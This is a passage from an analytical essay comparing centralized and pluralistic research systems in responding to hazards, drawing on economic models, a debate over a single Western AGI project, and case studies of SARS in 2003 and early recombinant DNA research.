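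Kortum doubts that competition is what holds alternatives back. He speculates that electric cars improved slowly because too few good people worked on batteries, and that a larger group would have learned from one another and attracted more researchers. If he is right, spreading researchers over many alternatives could leave every group too small to make progress, and someone might have to concentrate them in fewer groups.

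### Duplication, small studies and free-riding

Critics of pluralism object that separate funders pay for the same work twice. Nelson replied that people should be "wary in damning the wastefulness of independent and competitive efforts", since a second attempt may succeed where the first fails. But this argument depends on the attempts being different. Scherer simulated research as throwing darts at a board with 100 cells, each with a different payoff, and gave nothing for hitting the same cell twice. When 100 darts landed at random, about 36 were repeats. Researchers who can see each other's results will repeat less work, which is the point of Polanyi's jigsaw, but firms that keep their results secret prevent this.

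Many small studies may also leave a question unsettled. Suppose 8 percent of workers who never handle the solvent show signs of liver damage, compared with 10 percent of those who do. A study needs roughly 3,200 workers in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference at the usual threshold for statistical significance. If forty teams each study 80 workers per group, they examine the same number of people in total, but each team has only about a 7 percent chance of a significant result, compared with 5 percent if the solvent were harmless. About 37 of the 40 teams would report no significant effect, and the manufacturer could cite all of them. Many small trials during the COVID-19 pandemic had a similar weakness.

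If the teams had measured the same things in the same way, someone could have combined their results into one large study. Pedraza-Fariña makes a similar point about scattered warnings. She wants agencies to keep shared databases of the benefits and harms that researchers report, return that information to the researchers, and fund projects that cross disciplines. This requires a central body to collect and circulate information, but that body need not decide what everyone else may study.

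Free-riding is a harder objection to answer, because each of many funders can hope that another will pay. Ostrom (2010) asked whether action on climate change by many governments would lead to free-riding, inconsistent policies and gaming of the system. But she also argued that assigning a global problem to a single governmental unit has the same weakness, since nations can free-ride on one another's efforts. She thought small and medium-sized units, linked by information networks and monitoring, could build more commitment. In the solvent example, adding similar firms would not lead any of them to pay for the $10 million study, but an insurer that expected $12 million in claims would pay for it alone. A pluralistic system is therefore more likely to produce safety research if some of its members have much more at stake than others, or care about the result for reasons other than money.

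### One body, several approaches

Defenders of central direction can reply that one body can run several approaches. Nelson himself was advising the Air Force, a single buyer, and Scherer says that either one agency or a market of competing firms can pursue parallel paths. The atomic bomb project shows why an agency might want to. According to Scherer, the planners' ranking of the five methods of producing bomb material changed several times between 1940 and 1943. In December 1941 the centrifuge was one of the two favorites, but within a year the project had canceled the centrifuge production plant. A director who had backed only those two favorites would have had one method left.

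Those who give this reply accept much of the pluralists' case, because they grant that the people in charge do not know which approach is best and should not act as if they did. On this view, a country can also have rival approaches without many funders. The two sides still disagree over whether one body will choose approaches that are different enough and keep paying for them. Scherer warns that an organization running several attempts may favor certain broad technical approaches, which reduces the gain from each additional attempt.

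If a single funder supports four approaches, each with a 30 percent chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 76 percent. A 20 percent chance that the funder loses interest and cancels them all lowers this to 61 percent. If four separate funders each support one approach, and each independently has the same 20 percent chance of canceling, the chance of at least one success is 67 percent, a modest improvement. But the chance that all the work stops is 20 percent with one funder and 0.16 percent with four. This difference matters most when a funder stops the work because it would prefer not to know the answer.

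## The view that the answer depends on the task and the risk

A single funder can end every line of work at once, which helps when the work is dangerous but does harm when it is useful. Because of trade-offs like this, some economists and legal scholars think neither kind of system responds faster in general. They think the answer depends on the task, on how the hazard causes harm, or on how well the institution is designed.

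### One approval or two

The clearest argument for this view is a small model in *The Architecture of Economic Systems* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1985), which compares two ways of arranging judges who make mistakes. In a "hierarchy", a lower bureau reviews every project and forwards the ones it likes to a higher bureau, and a project goes ahead only if the higher bureau also approves it. In a "polyarchy", each project goes at random to one of two firms, and if that firm rejects it, the other can still accept it.

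Suppose that the two judges each approve a given project independently with probability *p*. The project passes the hierarchy only if both approve it, which happens with probability *p*<sup>2</sup>. It fails in the polyarchy only if both reject it, so it passes with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>2</sup>. Competent judges approve good projects more often than bad ones, so *p* might be 0.6 for a good safety project and 0.2 for a dangerous experiment.

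| Proposal | One judge approves | Passes the hierarchy | Passes the polyarchy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good safety project | 60% | 36% | 84% |
| Dangerous experiment | 20% | 4% | 36% |

The polyarchy is better at approving the safety project and worse at blocking the experiment, because a second decision-maker can approve a proposal that the first rejects. The formula for the chance that at least one of the two approves also underlies the unilateralist's curse and the benefit of Nelson's parallel prototypes.

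These probabilities translate into delays if the judges meet once a year and consider each case afresh. The safety project then needs an average of 1.2 meetings to win approval in the polyarchy and 2.8 in the hierarchy. If the dangerous experiment is already under way and must win renewal each year, the polyarchy takes an average of 1.6 meetings to end it, and the hierarchy takes just over one. The polyarchy is therefore quicker to start safety work but slower to stop dangerous work. Real judges seldom consider a case afresh, so a mistaken judge could prolong either delay by years.

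A centralized system is better at stopping dangerous work only if one official who sees the danger can stop it alone. Sah and Stiglitz point out that if a project goes ahead unless both bureaus veto it, the hierarchy gives the same results as the polyarchy. If a ministry needs signatures at two levels to halt a program, the probability that it ends the dangerous experiment at a given meeting is 0.8 × 0.8, or 64 percent, the same as for two independent funders.

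The two structures differ only when the judges disagree, in which case the polyarchy goes ahead with the project and the hierarchy drops it. The judges disagree about the safety project 48 percent of the time and about the dangerous experiment 32 percent of the time. If the two kinds of proposal are equally common, the hierarchy does better once the average dangerous experiment causes more than 1.5 times as much harm as the average safety project does good. If nine proposals in ten are safety projects, the harm must be more than 13.5 times the good. An experiment that could start a pandemic would easily pass that threshold, but one that could only ruin a laboratory's equipment probably wouldn't.

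All this assumes that judges apply the same standards in both structures. When Sah and Stiglitz let the judges choose their standards, the firms in the polyarchy became stricter than the bureaus, because nobody rechecks a firm's approvals and its rival has already rejected some of the projects it sees. In one example, the polyarchy then did better than the hierarchy when fewer than half of the proposals were good. With fixed standards, a worse set of proposals had favored the hierarchy.

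But the firms become stricter because they bear the losses from their own mistakes. A laboratory whose accident would mostly harm strangers has less reason to be careful, so this correction probably works better against bad investments than against dangerous experiments.

Most real systems mix centralized and pluralistic elements. In *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies*, Sah and Stiglitz (1988) compared committees with hierarchies and polyarchies and found that the best size for a deciding body and the best level of consensus within a committee depend on the circumstances. According to *The robustness of optimal organizational architectures*, organizations that adopt a pure hierarchy or a pure polyarchy usually have an inefficient design.

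### Why emergencies favor a coordinator

The model leaves out how long reviews take. Stiglitz (1989), in *Incentives, Information, and Organizational Design*, noted that hierarchies are prone to delay because one review must finish before the next begins, and a single official who lets papers pile up can hold up everything. Several people can review a project at the same time, but then the organization spends resources on reviews it might not have needed.

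Stiglitz wanted to explain why countries that complain about bureaucracy in peacetime turn to central control in wartime. Suppose a decision needs two pieces of information, collected by different people, and each takes one, two or three months with equal probability. Information goes stale, so neither person wants to finish before the other. If each expects the other to need three months, both will aim for the third month. A coordinator who learns at the outset how long each task will take can get the decision made sooner whenever neither task needs three months, which happens in four cases out of nine. Stiglitz showed that the coordinator becomes more valuable as an early decision becomes more valuable and, in most cases, as the times become harder to predict. War and new diseases both make early decisions more valuable and times harder to predict. But the coordinator only needs to know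 everyone's schedule and doesn't have to decide what they study.

Stiglitz also had a reason to expect central control to work best at first. Competition has already weeded out many bad producers by the time an emergency begins, so officials can choose among good ones. The longer they suspend competition, the less useful this earlier sorting becomes. Bush's wartime research office, which hired established laboratories and closed soon after the war, probably benefited from earlier competition in this way.

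### Risks that are easier or harder to manage

Edward Parson thinks the kind of risk matters more than how many bodies decide. In *Social Control of Technological Risks*, he argues that a society must know enough about how a hazard causes harm to choose a remedy, and have enough control to apply it. Control includes technical skill, legal authority and political support. He reviews about forty years of regulation, mostly environmental and safety regulation, and finds that industrial democracies have managed three kinds of risk comparatively well and three badly.

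| Record | Kind of risk | Examples | Parson's explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | New technology, familiar way of doing harm | Pollution from burning fuel | Scientists can trace the harm even if the technology is new |
| Good | Complex systems with built-in precautions | Nuclear power, civil aviation | Skilled organizations run them with several layers of safeguards, and few people oppose strict control |
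| Good | Research that might cause a catastrophe | Recombinant DNA, gain-of-function studies, particle colliders | Knowledge is poor, but public funders and small networks of researchers make control easy |
| Bad | Newly discovered way of doing harm | Smog, acid rain, ozone loss | The product is already in wide use, and its makers' self-interest mixes with real scientific doubt |
| Bad | Harm that depends on how people react | Smartphones, genetic enhancement of children | People's behavior is hard to predict, and controlling it may threaten their freedom |
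| Bad | Loosely defined technology | Synthetic biology, nanotechnology, artificial intelligence | One name covers many activities, so rules miss their target |

Parson's successes include long delays. Governments let millions of dirty cars onto the roads before they began cleaning them up. He calls this a success only because governments eventually controlled the pollution, and only if nature can tolerate the damage in the meantime. He also warns that his categories overlap and don't cover every case. When he wrote, the US government's pause in funding for some gain-of-function research was still in force, so he could not know how that case would end.

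If Parson is right, comparing biologists with chemical firms may be misleading. Recombinant DNA and gain-of-function research are both on the easier side of his distinction, while ozone depletion is on the harder side, so biologists could restrain themselves faster than firms gave up chlorofluorocarbons even if the number of decision-makers made no difference. Comparing the two biological cases is fairer because they involve similar kinds of risk.

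But the kind of risk can't be the whole explanation, because two accidents at civilian nuclear plants had very different death tolls. Parson reports that the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania exposed the public to so little radiation that the projected number of deaths is zero. The 1986 accident at Chernobyl, in the Soviet Union, killed about 35 people soon afterward, and he cites a projection of about 4,000 more deaths from cancer. Parson blames the Chernobyl disaster on dangerous design, poor training, reckless operation and a response that made matters worse, and institutions influence all of these.

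He also attributes the good record of research partly to who makes the decisions. Research is easier to control than a product on sale, he argues, because public agencies fund much of it and can attach conditions or impose a moratorium. Even when private funding is substantial, he thinks a public agency's decision puts pressure on everyone else. A field with no dominant public funder would lack much of this advantage, even if its experiments were just as dangerous.

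Parson expects the harder kinds of risk to become more common. His example is gene-editing kits that hobbyists could buy for about $200. Once thousands of people have such a tool, he sees little choice but to control research earlier or hope for the best. He therefore favors giving technically expert regulators broader powers, which they could tighten or loosen as they learned more, though he concedes that this raises problems of accountability. For Parson, as for Bostrom, a hazard that anyone can produce strengthens the case for central control.

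### Exploring and exploiting

The economic historian Carl Benedikt Frey argues in *How the Battle for Control Could Crush AI's Promise* (2025) that the answer depends on how mature a technology is. In his view, centralized bureaucracies are good at exploiting existing technology, while decentralized systems are better at exploring what nobody yet understands.

Frey's examples come from economic growth. The Soviet Union grew rapidly while it was adopting established methods of production, but it failed to gain much from computers. Its planners built a rival to Silicon Valley at Zelenograd, on the edge of Moscow, where officials directed the work. Japanese manufacturers worked closely with their suppliers, and by 1980 Japanese autoworkers were 17 percent more productive than American ones. About two-thirds of Japanese industrial research went into improving processes. Frey thinks this close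 coordination later slowed Japan's move into software, while American antitrust cases against IBM and AT&T kept the field open to newcomers.

If the pattern holds for hazards, many independent researchers should be faster at discovering that a solvent damages the liver and at finding a substitute when nobody knows where to look. Once a good substitute exists, a central authority should be faster at getting every factory to use it. A country would then want to shift from independent researchers to a central authority partway through the response, which few governments could do in time.

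However, Frey's evidence concerns productivity, and he does not test the pattern on safety research. He also groups together state planners, groups of allied companies and monopolies, although they make decisions in very different ways. The American wartime office fits his pattern poorly, because it was centrally directed but still explored several unproven ways of making material for an atomic bomb.

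### One Western AI project or several

The same dispute has arisen over artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that could match people at most intellectual work. In Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar consider whether the United States should merge its leading AI projects or shut down all but one. They count projects by who trains the most advanced models, so several companies training them under one strict regulator are still several projects, even though the regulator could stop any of them.

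A single project would have no domestic competitors, so it would have less reason to neglect safety in order to finish first. Davidson and Hadshar think this benefit could be modest. Teams inside the project might still race each other, and regulation could slow a race between companies. Competition can also improve safety, since rivals examine each other's systems and may publish safety research to look responsible.

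A single American project could ease or intensify a race with China. Pooling American computing power might lengthen the American lead and leave time for a pause at the most dangerous stage. But China might respond by centralizing its own work and trying harder to steal the American models. Pausing a project created to beat China might also be politically difficult, however long its lead. One project would have fewer systems to protect and more government help with security, but it would also be a more tempting target.

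Davidson and Hadshar worry most that a single project would concentrate power. It would leave fewer outsiders with the expertise and motive to expose wrongdoing, and its close ties to the government could make a coup easier. Rules could require openness and limit what the project may do, but the people in charge could abandon those rules more easily than a company could ignore its competitors. They conclude that the overall effect of centralizing is "very unclear" and guess that it would probably be harmful. They think that whether either arrangement is done well or badly matters more than which one is chosen.

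One reply to Davidson and Hadshar adapts Bostrom's urn metaphor. If every project is a separate gamble, more projects mean more chances of disaster. Unlike the unilateralist's curse, which comes from differences in judgment, this problem would remain even if all the developers agreed about the risk.

Davidson answered that one responsible company could also rescue the others. It might discover how to make advanced AI safe or produce evidence of danger that changes everyone's behavior. He thought this effect would dominate for some years, but that the balance could reverse once AI could design weapons capable of ending the world. His critic doubted that companies would give valuable secrets to their competitors.

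The same critic argued that several projects are only as secure as the weakest of them. If a thief had a 50 percent chance of stealing from one well-protected project, but only a 33 percent chance against each of three, the chance of at least one theft from the three would still be about 70 percent. Another commenter thought the most important effect of centralizing would be to greatly slow progress, which, if true, would help anyone who wants more time for safety research. Someone else objected that the American government of the day would put careless people in charge. One of the two authors later wrote that two projects were probably better than one, and also better than six.

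### The facts in dispute

Models can show which facts would favor each kind of system, but they can't supply the facts. The disagreement turns on these questions:

- Who notices a new hazard first, and is that person free to say so? Pluralists expect independent observers to raise the alarm sooner. Defenders of central direction must show that an authority can hear bad news and let others hear it too.

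- Can scattered laboratories stop dangerous work by agreement? The unilateralist's curse suggests that somebody will carry on, while Parson's account suggests that a small, close-knit field can hold together, at least for a time.

- Can a government funder stop the same kind of work faster? It controls the money, but it may need several internal approvals to withhold it, and it can't withhold money that comes from someone else.

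- Do competing firms turn to safer products without outside pressure? If they wait for a law or for frightened customers, having many firms does little to shorten the redirection lag.

- Whose safety does the central authority serve? The case for central direction usually assumes that the authority wants to protect the public. An authority that puts the security of the state first might act quickly and still leave the public more exposed.

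- How fast do researchers change subject, and do they stay? A directed budget might move people within months, but if they leave when the money runs out, a slower movement that lasts could produce more safety research.

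## SARS in 2003: who finds a hazard first and can say so

SARS is a fairer test than most episodes of who recognizes a hazard first, because scientists in three differently organized systems looked for the cause of the same disease within a few weeks of one another. In mainland China, the Ministry of Health decided when anyone could speak publicly about an outbreak, and only the Chinese Center for Disease Control and Prevention (Chinese CDC) could legally hold samples of the virus. In Hong Kong, a Chinese territory with its own government, university and government laboratories ran their own investigations. In March 2003 the World Health Organization (WHO) also brought together a network of laboratories in several countries. The comparison is imperfect. Hong Kong laboratories belonged to the WHO network, and mainland doctors had a long head start because they treated the first patients.

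### The search for the cause

The earliest known patient fell ill on November 16, 2002, in Foshan, in the southern province of Guangdong. Doctors there did not realize that the disease was new. A hospital in Heyuan, another city in the province, made the first formal report on January 2, 2003, after a restaurant chef had infected seven hospital staff members and a fellow patient. Health experts who went to Heyuan that day concluded that a virus was responsible.

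On January 27 investigators sent the provincial health bureau a report marked "top secret". According to a political analysis in the Institute of Medicine's *Learning from SARS* (2004), it lay unread for three days because nobody authorized to open it was available. The bureau then sent hospitals a bulletin, but many staff were away for the Chinese New Year. *SARS molecular epidemiology* (2007), by Guo-ping Zhao, a genome scientist who worked with Guangdong's epidemiologists from May 2003, gives a more favorable account. Zhao dates the province's first special warning to January 23 and says that by February 3 a province-wide system required daily reports even from places with no cases.

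None of this reached the public. Chinese regulations made any outbreak a state secret until the ministry, or a body it authorized, announced it. Rumors of a "deadly flu" spread by text message in Guangzhou, the provincial capital. On February 11 officials announced 305 cases and five deaths, and said the disease was under control. On February 23 the provincial propaganda bureau stopped further reporting.

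A week after the announcement, the Chinese CDC named Chlamydia, a kind of bacterium, as the cause. Its chief virologist, Hong Tao, had examined only two samples. On February 26, Yang Ruifu and Zhu Qingyu of the Academy of Military Medical Sciences in Beijing saw a coronavirus in an electron micrograph. Coronaviruses were then known in humans mainly as a cause of colds. This one was the cause of SARS, but the two scientists did not publicize their finding.

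By then the disease had left the mainland. A urologist from a Guangzhou hospital spent the night of February 21 at a Hong Kong hotel and infected 16 other guests, who started outbreaks in Hong Kong, Toronto, Singapore and Vietnam. Researchers at the University of Hong Kong had been looking for the cause since mid-February, when they heard about the outbreak in Guangzhou. After tests for the usual causes came back negative, they tried growing viruses in cells that laboratories seldom used for respiratory disease. Peiris and Poon recall in *The Cause of Severe Acute Respiratory Syndrome* that by March 17 monkey kidney cells were showing subtle changes.

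Walgate's *On the Science of SARS* dates the start of the WHO network to March 15, while WHO's press release, *Breakthrough Near on Fast-Spreading Pneumonia, U.N. Health Agency Reports*, dates it to March 17. WHO recruited 11 laboratories by telephone over the weekend of March 15 and 16, but they first reported to one another on Monday, March 17, so the joint search began that day.

| Date | Event | Days since first known case |
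|---|---|---|
| November 16, 2002 | First known patient falls ill in Guangdong | 0 |
| January 2, 2003 | Heyuan hospital reports a cluster | 47 |
| February 11 | Guangdong officials announce the outbreak | 87 |
| February 18 | Chinese CDC names Chlamydia as the cause | 94 |
| February 26 | Military scientists in Beijing see a coronavirus | 102 |
| March 17 | WHO network begins work | 121 |
| March 21 | University of Hong Kong tells the network it has grown a virus | 125 |
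| March 27 | The university announces a new coronavirus | 131 |
| April 16 | WHO confirms the coronavirus as the cause | 151 |

The Beijing scientists were 23 days ahead of Hong Kong's message to the network, 29 days ahead of the public announcement and 49 days ahead of WHO's confirmation. The official Chlamydia explanation came 57 days before that confirmation. The network took four days to find a promising virus and 30 to prove that it caused SARS. However, the four-day figure leaves out about a month of earlier searching in Hong Kong. Counted from mid-February, finding the virus took about five weeks.

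The 29 days are also the longest delay that the silence in Beijing could have caused. A picture of a virus in one sample does not prove that the virus causes a disease. Researchers would still have had to find it in other patients and confirm that healthy people did not have it. An early report would mainly have helped other laboratories decide where to look.

### Why the Beijing finding stayed quiet

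Enserink (2003) reported in *Science* that the military researchers kept quiet because their result contradicted the official line on Chlamydia. Only the Chinese CDC could legally hold samples, so researchers from other government institutes came back from repeated trips to Guangdong with none. Even the Chinese CDC had to bargain with local disease-control centers, which helps explain why Hong Tao had only two samples. The monopoly therefore kept evidence from potential critics and left the Chinese CDC itself poorly informed.

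Doctors in Guangdong were better placed to disagree, because they were treating the patients. Antibiotics, which normally work against Chlamydia, had failed in the Foshan case, and the experts in Heyuan had already blamed a virus. Zhong Nanshan, a respiratory specialist in Guangzhou and the most prominent dissenter, argued that Chlamydia might contribute to some deaths but did not cause the disease. The province went on treating the disease as probably viral. But the dissenters had no virus to offer as evidence, and the scientists who had a picture of one did not come forward.

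Officials may have been less sure in private than in public. According to the Hong Kong government, the mainland ministry told it orally on March 7 that it had identified no definite cause, and listed Chlamydia as only one of several common agents that laboratories had isolated. If the ministry already had doubts, it could have corrected the public account that day, two weeks before the Hong Kong result. Some senior Chinese scientists were still defending the Chlamydia theory at a meeting in Beijing in May.

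### How the network shared its results

WHO chose laboratories that had experience with many kinds of virus, access to samples and a record of working together, and all of them agreed to join. The members held a daily telephone conference and posted microscope pictures, test protocols and genetic sequences on a secure website. Several could then test material from the same patient by different methods. When scientists in Frankfurt had promising samples, the laboratory in Rotterdam sent a car overnight to collect some.

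The network also began with a mistake. On March 18 laboratories in Germany and Hong Kong reported signs of a paramyxovirus, a relative of measles, and suspicion fell on one that the Rotterdam laboratory had recently discovered, human metapneumovirus. Rotterdam might have been expected to favor the theory, but by March 21 it had found no trace of the virus in the Frankfurt samples, and it told the others so.

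Later that day the University of Hong Kong reported that it had grown a virus from two patients. Blood from SARS patients contained rising levels of antibodies to it, while blood donated long before the outbreak contained none. On March 22 an American laboratory and a Hong Kong government laboratory supplied pictures of particles that looked like coronaviruses, and the next day the Americans matched a genetic sequence to that family. Some members still suspected that the disease needed both the coronavirus and the metapneumovirus. In early April the Rotterdam laboratory infected monkeys with one virus, the other or both. The coronavirus alone caused the full disease, while the metapneumovirus alone caused only a mild cold.

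According to WHO's *Coronavirus never before seen in humans is the cause of SARS* (2003), 13 laboratories in 10 countries had taken part in the search for the cause by April 16. The two newest were Chinese laboratories, in Beijing and Guangdong, that had joined earlier that month. The Beijing laboratory was still reporting Chlamydia in samples from dead patients, and the Guangdong laboratory had found the coronavirus in two.

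The network worked much like Polanyi's jigsaw team, except that its members saw one another's results the same day instead of waiting months for publication. This required WHO to organize it, so the episode is poor evidence that independent laboratories coordinate themselves in an emergency. It is better evidence that an organizer does not need authority over the laboratories, since WHO did not own the samples, assign the hypotheses or decide who could publish.

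The network also restricted disclosure. Its members agreed not to use shared data for other purposes, and they could share results outside the network only with the consent of the laboratory that produced them. Unlike the Chinese rule, this left the veto with the laboratory itself, which could always announce its own findings, as the University of Hong Kong did on March 27.

### What China's mobilization produced

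China changed course under outside pressure. In late March the government agreed to send WHO daily electronic case reports, but on April 2 the cabinet, relying on a health ministry briefing, still declared the disease under effective control. Jiang Yanyong, a retired surgeon at a military hospital in Beijing, heard the health minister repeat the claim and e-mailed two television stations to say it was false. Neither station used his message, but *Time* magazine obtained the story and published it on its website on April 9.

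On April 17 the Communist Party's top leadership ordered accurate reporting and warned officials against hiding cases. Three days later the health minister and the mayor of Beijing lost their jobs. On April 23, six days after the leadership's order and 71 days after the announcement in Guangdong, the government set up a national headquarters and a fund of 2 billion yuan (about $250 million) for hospitals, equipment and treatment. By the end of May the authorities had disciplined nearly 1,000 officials for their handling of the epidemic.

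Research moved almost as fast. Hongkui Deng, a cell biologist at Peking University, stopped his laboratory's stem cell work for at least six months to study SARS. His students had asked to do so after one student's mother caught the disease. Specialists in proteins, anatomy and immunology across the country made similar changes. Government ministries set up new funds, extended grants that were about to expire and forgave missed deadlines. Enserink put the national SARS task force's budget at $13 million. These steps freed researchers from commitments that usually slow a change of topic, though many wanted to switch anyway.

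In May, the American virologist Ian Lipkin gave Chinese officials a plan covering drugs, vaccines and basic research. When he returned in July, he found they had completed almost all of it. By October, a Beijing team had published the structure of one of the virus's proteins. Yang Ruifu, who had kept quiet in February, worked with Lipkin's group at Columbia University on a genetic test for the virus. *Real-Time Polymerase Chain Reaction for Detecting SARS Coronavirus, Beijing, 2003* (Zhai, Briese and colleagues, 2004) describes the test's use on more than 700 samples.

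Zhao had never worked on viruses before 2003. On May 20 he persuaded Guangdong's disease-control center that about 30 viral genomes from early patients, with good records of how each patient was infected, would be more useful than hundreds without such records. The team eventually sequenced 29. It found that the virus had changed as it adapted to people, and dated the genomes' most recent common ancestor to mid-November 2002, consistent with the first known case. During the epidemic the Chinese CDC freely shared samples with researchers such as Zhao, which removed within months the obstacle that had kept other institutes out in February.

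Several research systems contributed to the search for the animal source. Scientists from Hong Kong and neighboring Shenzhen, on the mainland, found a nearly identical virus in palm civets, small mammals on sale in a Shenzhen market. Wild civets seemed free of it, which suggested that the market civets had caught it from another animal. Shuyi Zhang, a Beijing zoologist, suspected bats from May 2003 but concentrated on fruit bats, where he found few signs of infection. His search succeeded because a young colleague collected some horseshoe bats by mistake. In 2005 his group and a separate team in Hong Kong identified horseshoe bats as a natural reservoir of SARS-like viruses. The Hong Kong team found genetic traces of such a virus in 23 of 59 bats. The Chinese government and the European Commission had both funded Zhang's search.

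The controls that followed were less consistent. Guangdong banned the sale of wild animals during the epidemic and lifted the ban in September 2003. Four people caught SARS that December and January, three of them linked to a restaurant that served civet. The province restored the ban, and nobody has caught SARS from an animal since. In spring 2004 the virus also escaped from a Beijing laboratory and caused nine cases. Strict new rules then limited work on the virus to a few high-security laboratories, which made research safer but slower, even before scientific interest in coronaviruses declined.

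### China and Taiwan

A centralized government might still do better overall, despite its slow start, if its mobilization is effective enough. Schwartz (2012) makes this case in *Compensating for the ‘Authoritarian Advantage’ in Crisis Response*, which compares China with Taiwan. The "authoritarian advantage" is a government's ability to centralize decisions, count on public support and control what the media report. Taiwan was richer than China and had better health care. It is also an island, and its first patient came in March, when the danger was already public. Yet Taiwan had 346 cases and 37 deaths among 23 million people, while China had 5,327 cases and 349 deaths among 1.34 billion, by the figures Schwartz uses. That is about 15 cases per million people in Taiwan and 4 in China.

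Taiwan did well for five weeks, with 28 probable cases and no deaths. Then a laundry worker at a Taipei hospital infected more than two dozen people. The hospital at first sent patients elsewhere, and infections followed in eight other hospitals. Officials eventually took more than twelve days to classify a suspected case, and patients often spent that time in ordinary wards. Rival parties controlled the city and national governments, which cooperated badly. In one week, 160 doctors and nurses resigned. Taiwan quarantined more than 131,000 people but punished only 286 for breaking the rules.

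China, by contrast, required daily reports from every level of government and checked people for fever at hospital gates. It kept doctors and nurses on SARS wards for as long as three months and dismissed those who refused to serve. Neighborhood committees watched for people returning from affected areas. Schwartz's description of how this worked is persuasive. He rejects the Taiwanese government's claim that its exclusion from WHO caused its problems, because Taiwan could get the information from WHO's website and from American experts.

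His numbers are weaker evidence. Dividing China's cases by its whole population counts hundreds of millions of people who were never near the virus. Guangdong alone had 1,454 confirmed cases by the end of April among about 80 million people, or 18 per million, slightly above Taiwan's rate. Schwartz also cites a lower death rate among Chinese patients, about 7 percent against 11 percent in Taiwan. But in Hong Kong the rate ranged from zero among people under 25 to 52 percent among those over 64, so differences in patients' ages could explain the gap. The Institute of Medicine analysis also found that the manipulation of Chinese SARS statistics remained a serious problem after April 17, and reported cases tended to fall when superiors demanded fewer.

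The comparison also leaves out most of the harm China's silence did to other places. In the first five weeks of Taiwan's outbreak, 78 percent of cases came from mainland China or Hong Kong. Taiwan's poor response explains why the disease spread so widely inside its hospitals, but not why it arrived. Schwartz's evidence concerns containment after a government has decided to act, and gives little reason to think a centralized system will recognize a hazard sooner.

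Schwartz himself recommends that democracies settle in advance who is in charge, train civic groups and appoint a trusted spokesperson. Taiwan reorganized its epidemic controls after SARS, and it recorded fewer than ten deaths from COVID-19 in 2020. Planning seems able to give a democracy most of the advantage that Schwartz describes.

### Centralization, secrecy or deference

Attenborough (2010), in *‘Promoted by Hong Tao, the Chlamydia Hypothesis Had Become Well Established...'*, went back to Hong's research and concluded that he does not deserve to be remembered as an inept scientist. Popular histories often blame Hong. The paper examines one influential account, repeated by later writers, in which he promoted a patently false discovery, stifled debate and held back the international response by weeks.

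The network's records make that conclusion plausible. Laboratories in Germany also had samples containing Chlamydia, and the network's scientists thought that a second infection with Chlamydia or metapneumovirus might make SARS worse. Hong may well have seen what he reported and drawn too large a conclusion from two samples. The network's false lead was a similar mistake, but other members could test it within three days. Deference probably explains why the military scientists hesitated. It did so much harm because the senior scientist's agency also controlled the samples and spoke for the state.

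Zhao's review is less helpful here because its account of how scientists found the cause never mentions Chlamydia. He wrote it partly to answer the charge that Chinese scientists had been defeated. He does show that Guangdong doctors were observant and quick to act within their own province. They carried out the first three SARS autopsies in February, and a sample from one of them later yielded one of the earliest viral genomes. The mainland had the patients, the tissue and a picture of the virus, so a lack of scientific ability cannot explain the delay.

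Secrecy did the most damage, and it began weeks before anyone mentioned Chlamydia. Guangdong's epidemic peaked in the first week of February, when nobody knew the cause. Doctors everywhere eventually stopped the disease by finding and isolating patients, which depended more on being warned than on identifying the virus. The secrecy rules kept Guangdong's health officials from discussing the outbreak with other provinces or Hong Kong. A businesswoman who fell ill in Guangdong in late February went home to Shanxi, in northern China, unaware of the disease. She infected eight relatives and five hospital staff, and the family then traveled to Beijing for treatment. The military hospital that admitted Beijing's first case on March 2 knew little about the disease.

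Centralization is harder to judge, because China's system was partly centralized and partly fragmented. The health ministry could forbid doctors to speak, but it could not make other officials cooperate. Beijing's city government refused its help, and the army, which ran 16 of the capital's 175 hospitals, withheld their figures until mid-April. Political scientists call this "fragmented authoritarianism": authority below the very top is divided among bodies that must bargain with one another. A more centralized government might have gathered the facts sooner, but it could also have hidden them more effectively.

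Secrecy also occurs outside centralized systems. Hospitals in Taiwan, whose income depended on the number of patients they treated, often avoided reporting probable SARS cases for fear of scaring other patients away. But patients and staff could go to the press, and other hospitals had no duty to keep quiet. In China the same rules silenced everyone, and getting past them took a retired surgeon willing to speak out, a foreign magazine and pressure from WHO.

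The failure therefore came mainly from secrecy, which central control of information made effective. Central control of money and staff did little harm in 2003 and helped considerably after April. The two kinds of control can in principle be separated, since WHO coordinated a search without being able to silence any of the searchers. It is less certain whether a government that has one will give up the other. On May 12, China issued new emergency regulations requiring officials to report outbreaks promptly and truthfully. The same day, a Beijing newspaper warned that people who spread rumors about SARS could go to prison for up to five years.

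## Recombinant DNA: whether independent laboratories can restrain themselves

Unlike the doctors in Guangdong, the scientists who first worried about recombinant DNA could say so openly. Several of them were themselves splicing together genetic material from different organisms, and they feared that *E. coli*, a bacterium common in both laboratories and human intestines, might pick up genes for a toxin, antibiotic resistance or cancer and carry them out of the laboratory.

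### From a telephone call to a pause

In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford University, was planning to join bacterial genes to those of SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumors in hamsters. Janet Mertz, a graduate student in his laboratory, described the plan that June at a workshop at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory in New York. On June 28 Robert Pollack, a microbiologist there, telephoned Berg to object. According to *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (Fredrickson 1991), Berg sought other opinions and that autumn postponed the part of the experiment that involved *E. coli*. Fredrickson later directed the NIH and issued its rules on this research, so he had a stake in the story, but he worked from tape recordings of the main conference.

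Berg's decision bound only his own laboratory, and the field was very competitive. In August 1971 James Watson, who had helped discover the structure of DNA and now ran Cold Spring Harbor, listed ways of forcing a young NIH virologist, Andrew Lewis, to hand over some hybrid viruses. Lewis wanted recipients to acknowledge the possible hazard and take precautions first, but he sent samples the next month. The NIH later made outside researchers sign a similar agreement, and a number of them broke it.

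The worry became public in 1973. In June, at the Gordon Conference on Nucleic Acids, Herbert Boyer of the University of California, San Francisco, described how he and Stanley Cohen of Stanford had joined genes for resistance to two antibiotics. Two researchers asked for a discussion of the hazards, and the next morning the participants voted to ask the National Academy of Sciences for a committee to study them. The National Library of Medicine's *The Controversy over the Regulation of Recombinant DNA Research, 1975-1981* dates the call for a pause to this meeting, but the participants asked only for the committee in the letter that Fredrickson describes. The best date for recognition of the risk is September, when *Science* published the letter, more than two years after Pollack's call.

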